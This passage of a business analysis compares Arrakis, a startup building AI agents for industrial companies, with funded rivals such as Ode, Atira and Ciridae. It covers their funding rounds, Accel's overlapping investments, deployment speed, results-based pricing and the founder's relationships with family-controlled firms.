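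Archetype AI and Emanate overlap less with Arrakis. Archetype's agents read camera footage and sensor data to find faulty equipment, check how employees do their work and spot hazards, according to SiliconANGLE's *Archetype raises $35M to automate sensor data analysis with AI* (2025). Bezos's investment company took part in Archetype's Series A. Emanate's agents answer enquiries and look for new buyers for companies that sell industrial materials. Lichtenberg's *Peter Thiel-backed industrial AI startup emerges from stealth* (2026) reports Emanate's claim that the product raises customers' revenue by 60% to 80%. The claim is bold because the company then had fewer than 10 employees and was still developing the product with its first partners.

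| Company | Money raised | Valuation | Task | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | $37.5 million | $140 million | Purchasing, cash flow and other operations | Large and family-controlled industrial companies |
| Magentic | $18 million (Series A) | Not known | Purchasing decisions | Global manufacturers |
| Ciridae | $20 million (seed) | Not known | Rebuilding workflows around AI | Industrial and mid-sized companies, often with private equity owners |
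| Atira | $17.5 million | Not disclosed | Preparing bids | Makers of machinery and equipment |
| Archetype AI | $48 million | Not known | Monitoring equipment and sites | Manufacturers, builders and telecom companies |
| Emanate | Not disclosed | Not known | Sales | Distributors of industrial materials |
| Limitless Labs | $20 million (Series A) | Not known | Programming machine tools | Makers of precision parts |
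| PhysicsX | $300 million (latest round) | Nearly $2.5 billion | Engineering simulation | Engineering teams |
| Prometheus | Not known | Tens of billions of dollars | Engineering of physical products | Engineering companies |

Arrakis's $30 million Series A was large for a European company in this market. It was two-thirds larger than Magentic's and 50% larger than that of Limitless Labs in Israel, and closer to the $35 million that Archetype raised in California. Arrakis's $7.5 million seed round, however, was half the size of Atira's $15 million. These few rounds can't establish a European average, but Arrakis's seed round was ordinary or even small, and its Series A a few months later was unusually large.

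### What Accel's other investments mean

Accel led the seed rounds of Arrakis, Atira and Ciridae. The partner who spoke for the firm was Sonali de Rycker for Arrakis, Harry Nelis for Atira and Christine Esserman for Ciridae.

Backing similar companies is normal in venture capital. Most startups return little and a few return a great deal, so a fund that believes in a market has good reason to back several approaches to it. If a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies and nine return nothing, the tenth has to return $100 million for the fund to recover its money.

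The three investments are good evidence that Accel expects industrial companies to buy AI agents, but weaker evidence that it expects those companies to buy from Arrakis. They don't suggest that Accel has lost confidence in Arrakis, since it invested again in the Series A.

For now, the three companies can mostly avoid competing with each other. Atira handles bids, which Arrakis hasn't mentioned, and Ciridae works in the United States. But Arrakis wants to open an office in New York, and Atira is running a pilot with its first American customer. If a manufacturer asks Accel to recommend a supplier, Accel may have to choose among companies it has invested in. The founders also have reason to ask who at Accel sees their customer lists and prices.

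Accel also has a stake in Anthropic, as Quintanilla mentioned to Kahn, so it could profit even if Ode takes customers from Arrakis. This doesn't make Accel a bad investor for Arrakis.

### Which advantages could a richer rival copy?

The model makers would find it difficult to copy Arrakis's neutrality between models. Ode calls itself "Claude-first" and says it uses rivals' models where Anthropic's aren't suitable. But according to MarketScale, Fractional AI's 11-month partnership with OpenAI ended when Ode's owners bought Fractional AI. OpenAI's company has an even clearer conflict of interest, because its majority owner would lose revenue whenever it moved a customer to an open-weight model.

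OpenAI can reply that its engineers know what its next models will be able to do and can design for them. That helps more with a project that needs the best model available than with filling in a spreadsheet. Neutrality distinguishes Arrakis only from the model makers. A customer that mainly wants to avoid depending on one model supplier has many other options, including Palantir, which lets customers choose among models, and Accenture, which works with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

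Speed no longer sets Arrakis apart either. Quintanilla contrasts its promise to deploy within weeks with the months or years that older suppliers need. But Palantir's average time to get a customer started had already fallen to 14 days by 2020, Accel's Esserman credits Ciridae with working systems in days, and Atira's customers are up and running within a day or two. These times measure different things, and getting started with standard bidding software is much easier than connecting an agent to an old purchasing system. Siegel admits that Ode's projects can take months to produce a measurable result. Arrakis may well be faster, but it hasn't published how long its projects take.

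If Arrakis had a lot of industrial knowledge, a rival would need longer to acquire it, but much of what Arrakis has came with staff from Palantir. OpenAI also got Palantir experience by buying Northslope, and Atira's chief executive spent much of his time at Palantir working for a large German carmaker. A richer company can hire more people with that background. Repeated projects in one industry would give Arrakis knowledge that is harder to buy, but it hasn't specialised yet.

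Deployment engineers are scarce for now, which gives Arrakis some protection because rivals can't expand their teams overnight with money alone. Anthropic has started a $100 million programme to train 10,000 of them at its customers and partners by the end of 2027, according to Le Fil IA. This would make hiring easier for Arrakis and its rivals, but it would also give more industrial companies the staff to build agents themselves.

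Arrakis ties about half its fees to results, which is less unusual now than when it launched. Hyde, a startup backed by Bain Capital Ventures and General Catalyst, ties nearly half of its contract revenue to results such as car sales. It typically sends two engineers for about four weeks and charges a recurring fee for its platform. Fewer than 10% of Ode's customers pay performance bonuses, but Ode wants to raise that share. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that the private equity firms and AI companies behind such ventures are still working out how to charge.

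Customers may also like these fees less than suppliers expect. Neely describes a client that was paying about a dollar to process each document. Ode offered to do the project for a flat fee plus a share of any savings below 20 cents a document, and expected to get the cost down to about eight cents. On a million documents, that would have left $120,000 to share. The client refused because it believed Ode would succeed and wanted to keep the savings.

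Arrakis could have the same problem. Customers who trust the company have a reason to ask for a fixed price, so those who choose to pay by results may have the most difficult projects. Young companies with no track record need results-based fees more than well-known ones do, but a company with $1.5 billion can absorb far more failed projects. A rich rival could quickly copy the offer if it saw Arrakis winning customers with it.

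Ode already has better published terms on ownership. Most of its customers own the software it builds for them and may resell it, as LogicGate does. Arrakis would find that harder to offer because it wants to reuse its work. It could, however, keep the shared platform and let customers own the parts specific to them.

A rival can't simply buy Arrakis's relationships with family-controlled companies. The families can push a project through because they control the business, and private equity owners give OpenAI and Anthropic much the same advantage. But family-controlled companies usually aren't in private equity portfolios, so Blackstone or TPG can't introduce OpenAI or Anthropic to them. Owners who plan to pass a business on to their children may also prefer a supplier whose founder they can reach directly.

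These relationships probably depend heavily on Quintanilla himself. He can get to know a dozen owners well, but not a hundred, and most of the 30 people Arrakis plans to hire won't have his contacts. Family firms also have banks, lawyers and consultants they have trusted for decades, some of whom could recommend a rival. His connections give Arrakis a chance to reach owners before its rivals do, but it then has to do good enough work that owners don't want to switch.
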